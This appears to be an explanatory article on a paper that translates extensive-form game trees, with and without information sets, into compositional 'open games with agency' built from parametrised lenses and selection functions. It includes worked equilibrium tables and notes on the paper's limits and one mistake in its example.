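# Translating Extensive-Form Games into Open Games with Agency: the paper by Capucci, Ghani, Ledent and Nordvall Forsberg

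## What problem does the paper solve?

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* is a paper in mathematical game theory by Matteo Capucci, Neil Ghani, Jérémy Ledent and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg of the University of Strathclyde. It gives a procedure for turning any finite game tree, the usual diagram of a game played move by move, into an "open game", a game built from parts that can be joined together. The open game has the same Nash equilibria as the tree, even when some information is hidden from the players. The four posted the paper on arXiv in May 2021, presented it that July at the Fourth International Conference on Applied Category Theory in Cambridge, and published it in the conference proceedings in 2022.

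### Games drawn as trees

An extensive-form game is a game drawn as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each node is labelled with the player who moves there, each branch stands for a move, and each leaf lists a payoff for every player. A strategy fixes a move at every node where the player might have to act, including nodes that the player's own earlier moves put out of reach. It includes those nodes because judging a choice requires knowing what would have followed from a different one. A strategy profile is one strategy for every player, and it determines a single path from the root to a leaf.

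A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, a profile ω is an equilibrium when, for every player p and every alternative strategy ω′ open to p,

payoff of p under ω ≥ payoff of p when p alone switches to ω′.

The sign is "at least as great", so a player who could switch without gain or loss does not upset the equilibrium.

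Capucci and colleagues give two game trees that differ in who makes one of the decisions. Player 1 first chooses L or R. After L, player 2 chooses between L, which gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of (1, 3), and R, which gives (4, 0). After R, the choice is between L for (0, 0) and R for (8, 5). In one tree, a third player makes this last choice and always receives the same payoff as player 1. Choosing L at every node is then an equilibrium, because player 1 would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, player 2 would fall from 3 to 0, and play never reaches player 3's node. In the other tree, player 1 also makes the last choice. The same moves are no longer an equilibrium, because player 1 can change both decisions together and get 8.

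Many games also hide something. A card player cannot see the opponent's hand, and people who move at the same moment cannot see each other's moves. Trees express this with information sets. An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, so the player must choose the same move at all of them. If every information set contains a single node, the game has perfect information; otherwise it has imperfect information. In another of the paper's examples player 1 chooses L or R, player 2 then chooses ℓ or r, and the payoffs are these:

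| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 4) | (0, 0) |
| R | (5, 2) | (0, 2) |

If player 2 sees the opening move, one equilibrium has player 1 choose L while player 2 plans to answer L with ℓ and R with r. If player 2's two nodes are in the same information set, that plan is unavailable because it gives different answers at nodes player 2 cannot distinguish. The profile (R, ℓ), with payoffs (5, 2), is then an equilibrium. Capucci and colleagues mistakenly call it the only one. (R, r) also satisfies their definition, because player 1 gets 0 from either move against r and player 2 gets 2 from either move against R.

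Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Jules Hedges (2018) illustrates this with the market entry game in *Morphisms of open games*. A firm decides whether to enter a market where another firm already sells. If it stays out, the entrant gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, both firms choose at the same time whether to fight, say by cutting prices, or to accommodate each other. Mutual accommodation gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. In one equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. But if the entrant entered and accommodated, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such profiles by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every subtree that one can cut off without splitting an information set. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is entry followed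 by mutual accommodation. Capucci and colleagues prove their results for Nash equilibria and leave subgame-perfect equilibria to future work.

### Building games from smaller games

A theory is compositional if one can build a large system out of small ones and work out the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts and how they fit together. Hedges's doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016), takes programming as the model. Programmers can use a block of code through its interface, whether it contains one line or a million. According to Hedges, this is why teams can write robust software with millions of lines, while nobody works with game-theoretic models of comparable size.

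According to Capucci and colleagues, game trees are not compositional, because one cannot build larger games, together with their equilibria, from smaller ones. Trees can be combined by attaching one to a leaf of another, and the paper's definition builds each tree from its subtrees. But the equilibria of the parts do not determine the equilibria of the whole. In the market entry game, the profile with the empty threat is an equilibrium of the full game, even though the part of the profile that applies after entry is not an equilibrium of that subgame.

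The prisoner's dilemma is a small example of this. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but a single agent choosing for both would cooperate. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) call such effects emergent because the behaviour of the whole is not a simple function of the behaviour of its parts. They admit that this makes a compositional theory of games somewhat surprising.

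In their July 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues added some more practical complaints. Besides the tree, game theory has a second standard format, the normal form, which lists every player's strategies and the payoffs from each combination. They found that the normal form contains too little information, since it leaves out how the game is played. The tree contains too much, because it grows exponentially with the number of moves, so twenty yes-or-no moves in a row give more than a million leaves. Neither format makes the causal relationships clear. The most important drawback on their list was again the lack of compositionality, which confines both formats to small models.

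### Open games

Ghani, Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, whose paper appeared at a computer science conference in 2018, proposed open games as the remedy. An open game is a piece of a game with its edges left open. It takes in an observation about the past and puts out a move. Payoffs travel the other way: the open game receives them from whatever comes later and returns something to whatever came before. It has a set of strategy profiles and three further components:

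- The play function takes a strategy profile and an observation, and gives the resulting move.
- The coplay function takes a strategy profile, an observation and a payoff from the future, and gives the value to send back to the past.
- The best-response rule takes a context and gives the pairs of strategy profiles in which one is a best response to the other. A context consists of an observation and a function that assigns a payoff to every possible move. A profile that is a best response to itself is an equilibrium in that context.

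Coplay is the least familiar of these. Ghani and colleagues explain it with an example in which someone gives money to a friend who knows about champagne and asks him to buy a bottle. How much that person benefits depends on what the friend hands back, which depends on a shop that the model has not yet specified. Once the rest of the world is specified, the friend's coplay function computes what he hands back.

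Contexts are what make the equilibria composable. Suppose game G comes first and game H follows. The composition rule tests H at the state to which G's strategies lead. It tests G against a payoff function that already includes H's reaction: for each move y that G might make, H responds with its current strategies τ, the outside world assigns a payoff k, and H's coplay function carries the result back. With P for play and C for coplay, the payoff function for G is

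k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

The combined profile is an equilibrium if both tests succeed. An effect that seems to emerge only when G is combined with H is therefore already part of the description of G, as G's behaviour in one particular context. A second operation places games side by side so that they are played simultaneously.

Normal-form games are easy to translate with these tools, and the translation was called "trivial" in the 2021 talk. Each player makes one decision, so the translation places the decisions side by side and supplies the payoffs. Game trees are harder to translate, for two reasons.

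### What blocked the translation

The basic strategic unit of the 2018 theory is the decision, in which someone observes something, picks a move and tries to maximise a number. The definition doesn't record when two decisions belong to the same player. The composition rule tests each decision while holding the other fixed, which can give the wrong answer when one player makes both. Suppose the players choose L at every node of the tree above in which player 1 moves twice. Changing only the opening move lowers player 1's payoff from 1 to 0. Changing only the later move has no effect on the payoff, because play never reaches it. The profile therefore passes both tests and counts as an equilibrium, although player 1 could gain 7 by changing both moves.

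The 2018 theory can even treat games with different numbers of players as equal. To make composition behave well, Ghani and colleagues count two open games as equal when their strategy profiles can be matched so that play, coplay and best responses agree. With its payoffs built in, the prisoner's dilemma is then equal to a game in which one player picks the best of four options. They describe this as a technical consequence of how they chose to define equality, and note that a more elaborate construction avoids it. Still, the definition of an open game did not include the number of players.

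Information sets also link distant decisions, since a player must make the same move at every node in a set, even when the nodes lie on different branches. The 2021 paper handles both kinds of link by separating the arena, which defines how a game is played, from the selection functions, which represent what each player wants.

The other obstacle was branching, because sequential composition leads every move of the first game into the same second game, whereas different moves in a tree can lead to different games. In the market entry game, for example, staying out ends play, while entering starts a contest between two firms. Ghani and colleagues therefore restricted their theorem on sequential games to trees with a different player at each stage, where the stage number alone determines who moves and which moves are available. They wrote that going further was possible but would generally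 need new composition operators. Modellers could pad an irregular tree with dummy moves and attach large negative payoffs to plays that should not happen, which Hedges described in 2018 as encoding tricks.

Capucci and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that choice operators had been missing from open games apart from limited forms in software. Hedges had already defined an operator for external choice, in which the environment decides which of several games the players face, and had used it to work through the market entry game. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies*, also modelled a market entry game, using a "subgame conditioned" game for the second stage. Neither work translated arbitrary game trees. *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games* (2021), which sets out a separate category for games with general information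 structures, notes that Hedges's 2018 construction covers only games of finite length made from perfect-information and simultaneous-move fragments.

### The translation in Hedges's thesis

One proof for trees did exist, taking up eight pages of Hedges's 2016 thesis in a section that Hedges calls the most technically difficult of the work. It covers perfect-information games in which each player makes one decision and the available moves do not depend on earlier moves. For imperfect information, Hedges only sketched a two-player case in which the second player observes the information set containing the first player's move, but not the move itself. A general translation was "left for the future".

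Capucci and colleagues call their proof a significant improvement on the one in Hedges's thesis. It covers far more, but the two results concern different kinds of equilibrium. Hedges wanted subgame-perfect equilibria, so he changed the composition rule to require a later player's strategy to be a best response after every possible earlier play, including plays that the current strategies would never produce. The new rule no longer combined properly with simultaneous play, and the diagrams normally used to draw and manipulate open games stopped being valid. Two years later Hedges called it a "failed attempt". The 2021 translation keeps sequential composition working properly and covers games with irregular trees and hidden information, but the equilibria it preserves include those that rely on empty threats, which the thesis had excluded.

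## How does an open game with agency represent players?

An open game with agency consists of an arena, which fixes how the game is played and how payoffs travel back, and a selection function, which picks out the strategy profiles that the players would accept. The modeller represents players by dividing the arena's strategies and rewards among them. The division does not have to follow the order of play, so one player can make decisions at widely separated points in the game.

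### Lenses

Arenas are a kind of lens. A lens is a pair of functions that carry information in opposite directions. If X, S, Y and R are sets, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

get: X → Y

put: X × R → S.

Get maps x forwards to y. The outside world returns some r in response to y, and put combines r with the original x to produce s, which goes back to wherever x came from. Two lenses compose when the first ends at the pair of sets where the second begins. The get functions then run in order, and the put functions run in reverse.

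If 1 is a set with a single element, a lens from (1, 1) to (X, S) amounts to an element of X, because all it does is pick one. A lens from (X, S) to (1, 1) amounts to a function from X to S, because the only input to put besides x is the single element of 1, which carries no information. Starting points and payoff functions are therefore lenses, and can be attached to a game by ordinary composition.

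A parametrised lens has one more input on the way forwards and one more output on the way back than an ordinary lens. Adding parameters (P, Q) to a lens that runs from (X, S) to (Y, R) changes its starting pair to (P × X, Q × S) and leaves its end the same. Capucci and colleagues credit the idea to Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, who used it to describe supervised learning. In a neural network, the extra input is the network's weights and the extra output is the change to make to them. In a game, the extra input is the players' strategies and the extra output is their rewards.

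Parametrised lenses keep all their parameters when they compose. Suppose K has parameters (P, Q) and runs from (X, S) to (Y, R), while L has parameters (P′, Q′) and runs from (Y, R) to (Z, T). Given p, p′ and x, the forward pass is

y = get_K(p, x), then z = get_L(p′, y).

When a value t arrives from later in the game, L turns p′, y and t into feedback q′ and a value r. K then turns p, x and r into feedback q and a value s. The composite has parameters (P × P′, Q × Q′), so a chain of ten decisions has ten inputs for strategies and ten outputs for rewards. The values y and r are internal to the composite, but the parameters stay accessible from outside.

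### The arena and its six sets

Capucci and colleagues define an open game with agency as an arena together with a selection function. The arena is a parametrised lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) with parameters (Ω, ℧), and the paper calls its two functions play and coplay:

play: Ω × X → Y

coplay: Ω × X × R → S × ℧.

The last symbol is an upside-down omega, which Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, pronounce "coméga".

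A sale illustrates what each set contains. A firm chooses a list price, a salesperson chooses a discount, and a customer chooses whether to buy. The salesperson keeps a tenth of the revenue and gives the rest to the firm.

| Set | What it holds | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| X, states | what the game receives from the past | the list price |
| Ω, strategy profiles | the players' strategies | no discount, 5% or 10% |
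| Y, moves | what the game passes on | the price offered |
| R, utilities | what comes back from the future | the customer's payment |
| ℧, reward vectors | what the players themselves receive | the commission |
| S, coutilities | what the game returns to the past | the firm's share |

Utility comes from the rest of the world, and the coplay function uses it to compute rewards, which are what the players care about. In the 2018 theory, coplay produced only the coutility. Capucci and colleagues point out in the cybernetics paper that earlier versions of open games left the rewards implicit.

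### Selection functions and equilibria

Nothing in the arena determines which discount the salesperson prefers. That is the job of the selection function,

ε: (Ω → ℧) → P(Ω),

where P(Ω) is the collection of all subsets of Ω. A selection function takes a complete table of what each strategy profile would earn and returns the profiles that are acceptable. The standard one is argmax:

argmax f = {x : f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every x′}.

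Argmax returns a set because the best option may not be unique. In an April talk, *Games with players*, Capucci (2021) illustrated this with broccoli, a strawberry and cherries. The eater is indifferent to the broccoli and equally happy with either fruit, so argmax returns both fruits.

Players need not be maximisers. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, uses a selection function that accepts every option whose value is within a fixed margin of the best. Changing the kind of player does not change the arena.

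To compute equilibria, one first closes the arena with a context, here a state x and a payoff function k: Y → R. Since both are lenses, closing the arena is just composition. What remains is a function from strategy profiles to reward vectors. Its value at ω is the ℧ part of

coplay(ω, x, k(play(ω, x))).

The equilibria are whatever the selection function returns when given this function. Writing composition from left to right with semicolons,

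Eq(x, k) = ε(x ; A ; k).

Suppose the list price is £100 and the customer will pay any price up to £95. With no discount there is no sale and no commission. A 5% discount earns the salesperson £9.50, and a 10% discount earns £9. Argmax returns the 5% discount. A salesperson satisfied with any commission within £1 of the best would accept either discount.

Every open game with agency determines an open game in the 2018 sense, which keeps the strategies, play and the coutility part of coplay, and uses Eq to decide which profiles are equilibria. Capucci and colleagues note in the cybernetics paper that the reverse does not hold. An older open game records which profiles are equilibria but not which rewards and preferences made them so.

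### The Nash product

With several players, each one's selection function should apply only to that player's own choices. Let ε be a selection function for a player who chooses x, and η one for a player who chooses y. Let k(x, y) be the pair of rewards, with k₁ and k₂ as its two entries. The Nash product of ε and η is

(ε ⊠ η)(k) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(k₁(−, y)) and y ∈ η(k₂(x, −))}.

The dash marks the choice that varies. To test x, one holds y fixed, lists what the first player would earn from each alternative to x, and checks whether ε accepts x from that list. The test of y works the same way with x fixed. A pair belongs to the Nash product if it passes both tests.

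In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual defection passes both tests. Mutual cooperation fails because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. With argmax for both players, the Nash product returns exactly the Nash equilibria of a two-player game. Ghani writes this as "Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax" and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept, which can be built from individual maximisation and a general rule for combining players.

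Capucci and colleagues prove the same for any number of players in their first theorem. A normal-form game has a set of actions A_p for each player p and a utility function u_p on the set A of all combinations of actions. In the arena for this game, play outputs the chosen actions unchanged, and coplay returns the utilities unchanged as rewards. The selection function is the Nash product of one argmax per player.

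The proof takes two steps. First, close the arena with u as the payoff function. Since neither direction changes anything, the resulting function from strategies to rewards is u itself. Then apply the Nash product. A profile a passes if, for every player p,

a_p ∈ argmax of u_p(a with p's action replaced by a′_p), as a′_p varies.

By the definition of argmax, this means that p cannot get a higher utility by changing only p's own action, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The theorem justifies the name "Nash product", but it tests the new definition only lightly, because each player in a normal-form game makes a single choice and there is no question of which decisions belong to which player.

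### Giving decisions to players

The definition so far has a set of strategy profiles but no list of players, and Capucci and colleagues add one in a further definition. An open game with players P has a strategy set Ω_p, a reward set ℧_p and a selection function ε_p for each p in P. The full set Ω is the product of the Ω_p, ℧ is the product of the ℧_p, and ε is the Nash product of the ε_p. The prisoner's dilemma now has a set of two players, which distinguishes it from the one-player choice among four options that was equal to it in the 2018 theory.

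A player is then a set of strategies, a set of rewards and a selection function, which is less than many people mean by an agent. In the April talk, Capucci described these as ways to act in the world, observe it and evaluate it. The talk also explained that players need separate treatment because an agent may observe and act at several causally distant points, whereas an arena can be described one piece at a time because it is "just information plumbing".

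Reparametrisation connects those points by attaching a lens w from (Ω′, ℧′) to (Ω, ℧) on the players' side of an arena with parameters (Ω, ℧). The get function of w translates the new strategies into the old ones before play, and its put function translates the old rewards into new ones afterwards. The states, moves, utilities and coutilities stay the same, so the arena still fits together with its neighbours.

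**Regrouping** changes which player makes a decision. If two players meet in one game and then in another, composing the two arenas produces four players, because composition keeps all the parameters and does not merge a player's two appearances into one. Regrouping uses a function r that maps each old player to the new player who takes over their decisions. The strategy set of a new player q is the product of the strategy sets of all the old players mapped to q, and rewards combine in the same way. The lens only rearranges the lists of strategies and rewards. If r maps no old player to q, q is a dummy player with exactly one strategy and no influence on the game.

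**Tying** forces several decisions to be the same. Suppose a player makes two independent choices from a set M. The lens that Capucci and colleagues call clone has get(m) = (m, m), so the player chooses once and the arena receives two copies. Its put function passes the reward through unchanged. In their July 2021 talk, they gave the example of a repeated game in which the players must use the same strategies in every round. They also allowed the feedback to be combined in other ways, such as adding it up or taking the maximum. The paper also uses tying to handle information sets.

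Machine learning uses the same device, called weight tying. The cybernetics paper by Capucci and colleagues describes a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for each kind of sample. A copying lens sends the same weights to both appearances and adds the two changes that come back, so the two appearances form a single learner.

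**Reward sharing** changes what a player sees of the outcome. If a player earns a separate reward in each of n rounds, a lens can add up the rewards and leave the strategies unchanged, so the selection function receives a single total. Reward sharing and regrouping together can also model a coalition whose members pool their profits. The cybernetics paper applies both to the prisoner's dilemma by giving the two decisions to one agent, who adds the two payoffs. The totals are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if exactly one side defects and 2 for mutual defection. The solution therefore moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, although the arena is the same.

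In this paper, agency means linking decisions that are far apart in the game. Capucci and colleagues summed this up in the July talk as "agency is non-local". They noted that one cannot obtain a game with linked decisions just by composing or choosing between smaller arenas. The link has to be added to the whole, from the players' side.

### Why preferences come last

It would be convenient to give each small game its selection function at the start and let the preferences follow along as the game grows. The pair of trees from the previous section shows what goes wrong. In the three-player version, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

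| Opening move | Reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| L | player 2 plays L | (1, 3, 1) |
| L | player 2 plays R | (4, 0, 4) |
| R | player 3 plays L | (0, 0, 0) |
| R | player 3 plays R | (8, 5, 8) |

Choosing L at every node is again an equilibrium. The selection function argmax returns L for players 1 and 2, and it returns both moves for player 3 because play never reaches player 3's node.

Now regroup players 1 and 3 into one player, who chooses a pair of moves. Keep player 2 at L. The separate tests and the joint one disagree:

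| First and third moves | Reward | Accepted by argmax ⊠ argmax | Accepted by a single argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1 | yes | no |
| L, R | 1 | no | no |
| R, L | 0 | no | no |
| R, R | 8 | yes | yes |

The Nash product of two argmaxes accepts (L, L) because it tests each move separately. With a single argmax, (L, L) is no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibria are profiles in which the merged player chooses R both times, for payoffs of 8 and 5. Ghani and colleagues had already noted that two maximisers taken together need not form a maximiser. In this example, testing the moves separately does not guarantee that the players coordinate, even though their interests are identical.

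After regrouping, the new player receives a pair of rewards, one from each old player, such as (1, 1) or (8, 8). Argmax as used here needs a single number, so completing the merger takes a further lens that turns the pair into one number. In this tree the two entries always match, so the preferred moves are the same whether the lens keeps one entry, giving the 8 of the two-player tree, or adds them, giving 16. In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice of lens changes the preferred moves. An agent that controls both prisoners will have both cooperate if it adds the rewards. If it keeps only the first prisoner's reward, it will have the first defect and the second cooperate, for a payoff of 3. The modeller has to choose the lens, because the old players' preferences do not determine which one is right.

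A reparametrisation lens from the new strategies to the old ones turns an arena for the old strategies into an arena for the new. The same lens carries selection functions in the opposite direction, so given preferences over the new strategies, one can compute the resulting old profiles. But here too there is no general way to get from the old preferences to the new ones, which a merger would require.

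Capucci and colleagues therefore build games in two stages. They first assemble the whole arena and use reparametrisation to connect its decisions to players. Then they give each player a selection function and combine these with the Nash product. Finished games can also be composed, sequentially or in parallel, by taking the Nash product of their selection functions. But if one person plays in both games, the product tests that person's decisions separately, which repeats the 2018 theory's error of confusing Nash equilibria with "one-shot deviations". Capucci had listed the correction of this error as the first benefit of the new approach.

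The drawback is that games are less compositional than arenas. The paper calls selection functions highly non-compositional and describes the second stage as work in progress. In *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, Capucci (2022) later made the selection functions part of the reparametrisation.

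## How is a game tree turned into an open game?

The translation builds an arena from the tree, working from the leaves to the root, and then gives each player an argmax. It adds the payoffs last, as part of the context. Sequential composition alone cannot build the arena, because different moves can lead to different subtrees. Capucci and colleagues therefore define external choice, which joins several arenas into one, where the environment determines which of them the players face.

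### External choice

Suppose there is an arena A_i for each label i in some set. The players must be ready for any of these arenas, so a strategy φ for the joined arena contains a strategy φ_i for every A_i. The incoming state is a pair (i, x), in which i picks the arena and x is a state for that arena. The two functions are

play(φ, (i, x)) = (i, play_i(φ_i, x))

coplay(φ, (i, x), r) = ((i, s), (i, u)), where (s, u) = coplay_i(φ_i, x, r).

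The reward u comes only from the arena that the environment picked. The rest of φ has no effect on this run of the game, but it matters for equilibria, because a different earlier move might have led to a different arena.

The arenas can differ in everything except their set of utilities R, because r comes from outside without a label. Game trees meet this condition, since every leaf lists one payoff per player. One of the arenas can have no players. This allows what Capucci and colleagues call a stopped arena, in which a new player first chooses between "stop" and "go", and only "go" leads to further decisions. The market entry game has this shape and needs no dummy moves. Hedges's earlier external choice operator joined whole open games, including their equilibria, whereas this one joins arenas, with preferences added later.

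With internal choice, the players pick the arena, so a strategy consists of an arena's label and a strategy for that arena alone. If one arena has three strategies and another has two, their external choice has 3 × 2 = 6 strategies and their internal choice has 3 + 2 = 5. Internal choice does not specify which player picks, so the modeller has to add a rule, such as a majority vote with a default arena if there is no majority.

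The translation needs only external choice, even though a player picks the branch at each node. It represents the player's pick as an ordinary decision, which is part of the environment for the subtrees that follow.

### From nodes to arenas

Capucci and colleagues define game trees recursively. A tree is either a leaf, which holds a payoff for every player, or a node, which holds a player, a number n of moves and n smaller trees. PET-to-arena, their translation of trees with perfect information, has one rule for leaves and one for nodes.

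The basic building block is Dec, an arena for a single decision. Its play function outputs the player's chosen move. Its coplay function receives a utility and makes two copies, one as the player's reward and one as the coutility for whatever came before. In the translation, this utility is a list of payoffs, one for each player.

At a node where player p has n moves, the translation works as follows:

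1. Make a Dec arena with n moves.
2. Translate the n subtrees and join the results by external choice.
3. Put Dec in front, so that p's move m becomes the label that picks the m-th subtree.
4. Regroup, so that p's decision here and p's decisions in the subtrees form one strategy.

Writing A_m for the translation of the m-th subtree, the arena before regrouping is

Dec ; merge ; (A_1 & … & A_n).

The external choice returns a list of payoffs labelled with m, but Dec takes a list without a label, so merge removes the label. The players' side then has two copies of the payoffs, one from Dec and one from the subtree. The two are identical, so the translation discards the subtree's copy and gives each player their own entry from Dec's.

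A leaf becomes an arena with no choices, which copies whatever payoffs it receives. The payoffs written at the leaf are not part of the arena, so two trees with the same shape and the same players at their nodes have the same arena even if their payoffs differ. The finished arena outputs a path from the root to a leaf, and the context supplies the function that looks up the payoffs at the end of that path.

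In Hedges's thesis, wires copy all the earlier moves and carry them to the next player, whose strategy is a function from histories to moves. In the 2021 translation, a decision receives no information. Each node instead has its own Dec arena, and the external choice selects the one that belongs to the history so far. Different histories can then lead to different players, different numbers of moves or the end of the game. The translation needs one decision for every node, so it does not reduce the exponential growth of trees.

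### Why the equilibria agree

The last step in building the open game is to give each player an argmax over their own strategies and combine these with the Nash product. By Theorem 2, the equilibria of this open game in the context given by the tree's payoff function are exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree.

Capucci and colleagues give no proof, but a short one seems to follow from the recursion. It uses two facts about the arena of any tree. Given a strategy profile, play outputs the path that the profile produces in the tree. Given a list of payoffs r, coplay rewards each player with their own entry in r and passes all of r back.

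Both facts hold for a leaf, which has only one path and copies r. Suppose they also hold for the subtrees of a node. A profile for the whole tree consists of a move m at the node and a profile for each subtree. Dec outputs m, and the external choice then runs the m-th subtree with that subtree's profile. By assumption, this produces the correct path through the subtree, and adding m to the front gives the correct path through the whole tree. On the way back, the subtree returns r, merge removes the label, Dec copies r, and regrouping gives each player their entry. By induction, both facts hold for every finite tree.

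Closing the arena with the tree's payoff function therefore gives a function that sends each profile ω to the payoffs at the end of ω's path. The Nash product accepts ω when, for every player p,

ω_p ∈ argmax over ω′_p of (payoff of p when p alone switches to ω′_p).

As with normal-form games, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Regrouping lets ω′_p vary over complete strategies, so the test covers changes to several of a player's decisions at once.

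The argument also works for payoffs that are not numbers. The paper requires only a set of rewards with an ordering, and both argmax and the definition of Nash equilibrium use that ordering to compare rewards.

The induction never mentions preferences, which keeps it short. In his thesis proof, Hedges had to carry the best-response function through every composition.

PET-to-arena keeps a separate decision for every node and records which decisions lead to which others. Theorem 2 shows that this translation preserves the Nash equilibria. Preserving them is not hard in itself, since one can always convert a tree to normal form, as Capucci pointed out in his April 2021 talk, and the first theorem of the 2021 paper translates normal-form games without changing their equilibria. But converting to normal form makes each player's whole strategy a single choice.

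### Adding information sets

For games with hidden information, Capucci and colleagues label each node with an information set instead of a player. Each information set has a player and a number of moves, so nodes with the same label automatically share both. A player's strategy consists of one move for each of that player's information sets in the tree.

The translation first removes the information sets by replacing each label with its player. This leaves a tree with perfect information, which PET-to-arena turns into an arena. But the arena has too many strategies, because a player can still choose different moves at nodes they should not be able to tell apart. The last step on the arena therefore applies the lens clone, which copies one move per information set to every node in that set.

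In the paper's formula for get, the profile at a node appears as a pair (m, φ). The move m has to be the one the profile assigns to the node's label, and φ has to be the same profile restricted to the labels in each subtree. If φ could contain an independent profile for each subtree, two nodes in one information set could receive different moves.

Once the moves are tied, each player gets an argmax over the remaining strategies. By Theorem 3, the equilibria are again exactly the Nash equilibria of the original tree. This theorem also has no printed proof, but the argument for Theorem 2 needs only a small addition. Copying a player's moves to the nodes of each information set gives the same path as playing them in the original tree, so the closed arena gives the same payoffs. Each argmax compares only strategies that respect the information sets, as the definition of Nash equilibrium for these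 games requires.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, player 2 may or may not see player 1's opening move. The payoffs are (1, 4) after Lℓ, (0, 0) after Lr, (5, 2) after Rℓ and (0, 2) after Rr.

Suppose first that player 2 sees the opening move. The arena has a Dec for player 1, followed by the external choice of two Decs for player 2. Regrouping combines player 2's two decisions into one strategy, such as "ℓ after L, r after R", which the table below writes as ℓr. If player 1 chooses L and player 2 has this strategy, the first Dec outputs L, the external choice runs player 2's left-hand Dec, and the arena outputs the path Lℓ. The context then returns the payoffs (1, 4), which are 1 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.

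Player 1 has two strategies and player 2 has four, which makes eight profiles:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | A profitable change | Nash | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | ℓℓ | (1, 4) | player 1 to R, for 5 | no | no |
| L | ℓr | (1, 4) | none | yes | yes |
| L | rℓ | (0, 0) | player 2 to ℓ after L, for 4 | no | no |
| L | rr | (0, 0) | player 2 to ℓ after L, for 4 | no | no |
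| R | ℓℓ | (5, 2) | none | yes | yes |
| R | ℓr | (0, 2) | player 1 to L, for 1 | no | no |
| R | rℓ | (5, 2) | none | yes | no |
| R | rr | (0, 2) | none | yes | no |

The open game returns all four Nash equilibria. Two of them are not subgame-perfect, because player 2 plans to answer L with r, which would give player 2 a payoff of 0 instead of 4. Player 1 does not choose L in these two equilibria, so the plan does not lower player 2's payoff.

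Now put player 2's two nodes in one information set. The arena stays the same up to the last step, when clone copies a single choice of ℓ or r to both of player 2's decisions. Four profiles remain:

| Profile | Payoffs | A profitable change | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L, ℓ) | (1, 4) | player 1 to R, for 5 | no |
| (L, r) | (0, 0) | player 2 to ℓ, for 4 | no |
| (R, ℓ) | (5, 2) | none | yes |
| (R, r) | (0, 2) | none | yes |

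The open game therefore returns both (R, ℓ) and (R, r) as equilibria, but Capucci and colleagues list only (R, ℓ). This mistake in their example does not affect Theorem 3.

These two equilibria are the ones from the longer table in which player 2 gives the same reply to both moves. More generally, if strategies are pure and no path passes through the same information set twice, a profile is an equilibrium of the game with hidden information exactly when its untied copy is an equilibrium of the game without it. If the other players' strategies are fixed, any path that a player could reach by choosing moves node by node is also reachable with one move per information set, because the path never requires two different moves at the same set. The player can therefore get the same payoffs in both games, so hiding information removes some profiles but does not change whether the others are equilibria.

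It can change which equilibria are subgame-perfect. In the second game, cutting off either of player 2's nodes would split the information set, so the only subgame is the whole game, and both (R, ℓ) and (R, r) are therefore subgame-perfect.

The two players in the second game in effect move at the same time, so two decisions placed side by side would describe it with one fewer Dec. In their July 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues noted that the translation often produces games that could be simplified this way. They left open whether redrawing the diagram could simplify them systematically.

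### What the theorems cover

The theorems apply to finite trees, and the players use pure strategies, so they never randomise. The 2021 paper's trees also have no chance moves. The standard definition of an extensive-form game, which Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues give in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), includes an extra player called chance, who picks moves with fixed probabilities. Capucci and colleagues use a card player's unseen hand to introduce hidden information, but their theorems don't cover a game that begins by shuffling the deck.

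Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and their translations have none either. Extending Theorem 3 to players who randomise would require specifying how they do it, because the 2021 trees allow players who forget their earlier choices, and for them the method can affect whether an equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the kicker chooses a direction twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and can score only if the two agree. If the kicker randomises separately each time, the game has no Nash equilibrium. If the kicker can randomise over complete plans, it has one, in which the kicker plays left-left and right-right with equal probability.

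The trees also allow one information set to occur twice on the same path, so a player cannot tell whether they have already been there. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, and many definitions rule it out. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls the rule against it the "Heraclitus property". *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes absentmindedness by assuming, roughly, that players always know how many actions have been taken.

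Theorem 3 holds for absentminded players too, since its proof does not require a path to meet each information set only once. But the equilibria may be of little use. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, a driver passes three identical exits and gets 6 for taking the third and 0 otherwise. Without tying, the driver would continue twice and then exit, but with tying, the only pure strategies are to exit at once or never to exit. Both give 0, so both are equilibria. A driver who continued with probability 2/3 at each exit would get 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9 on average, but the translation has no such strategy.

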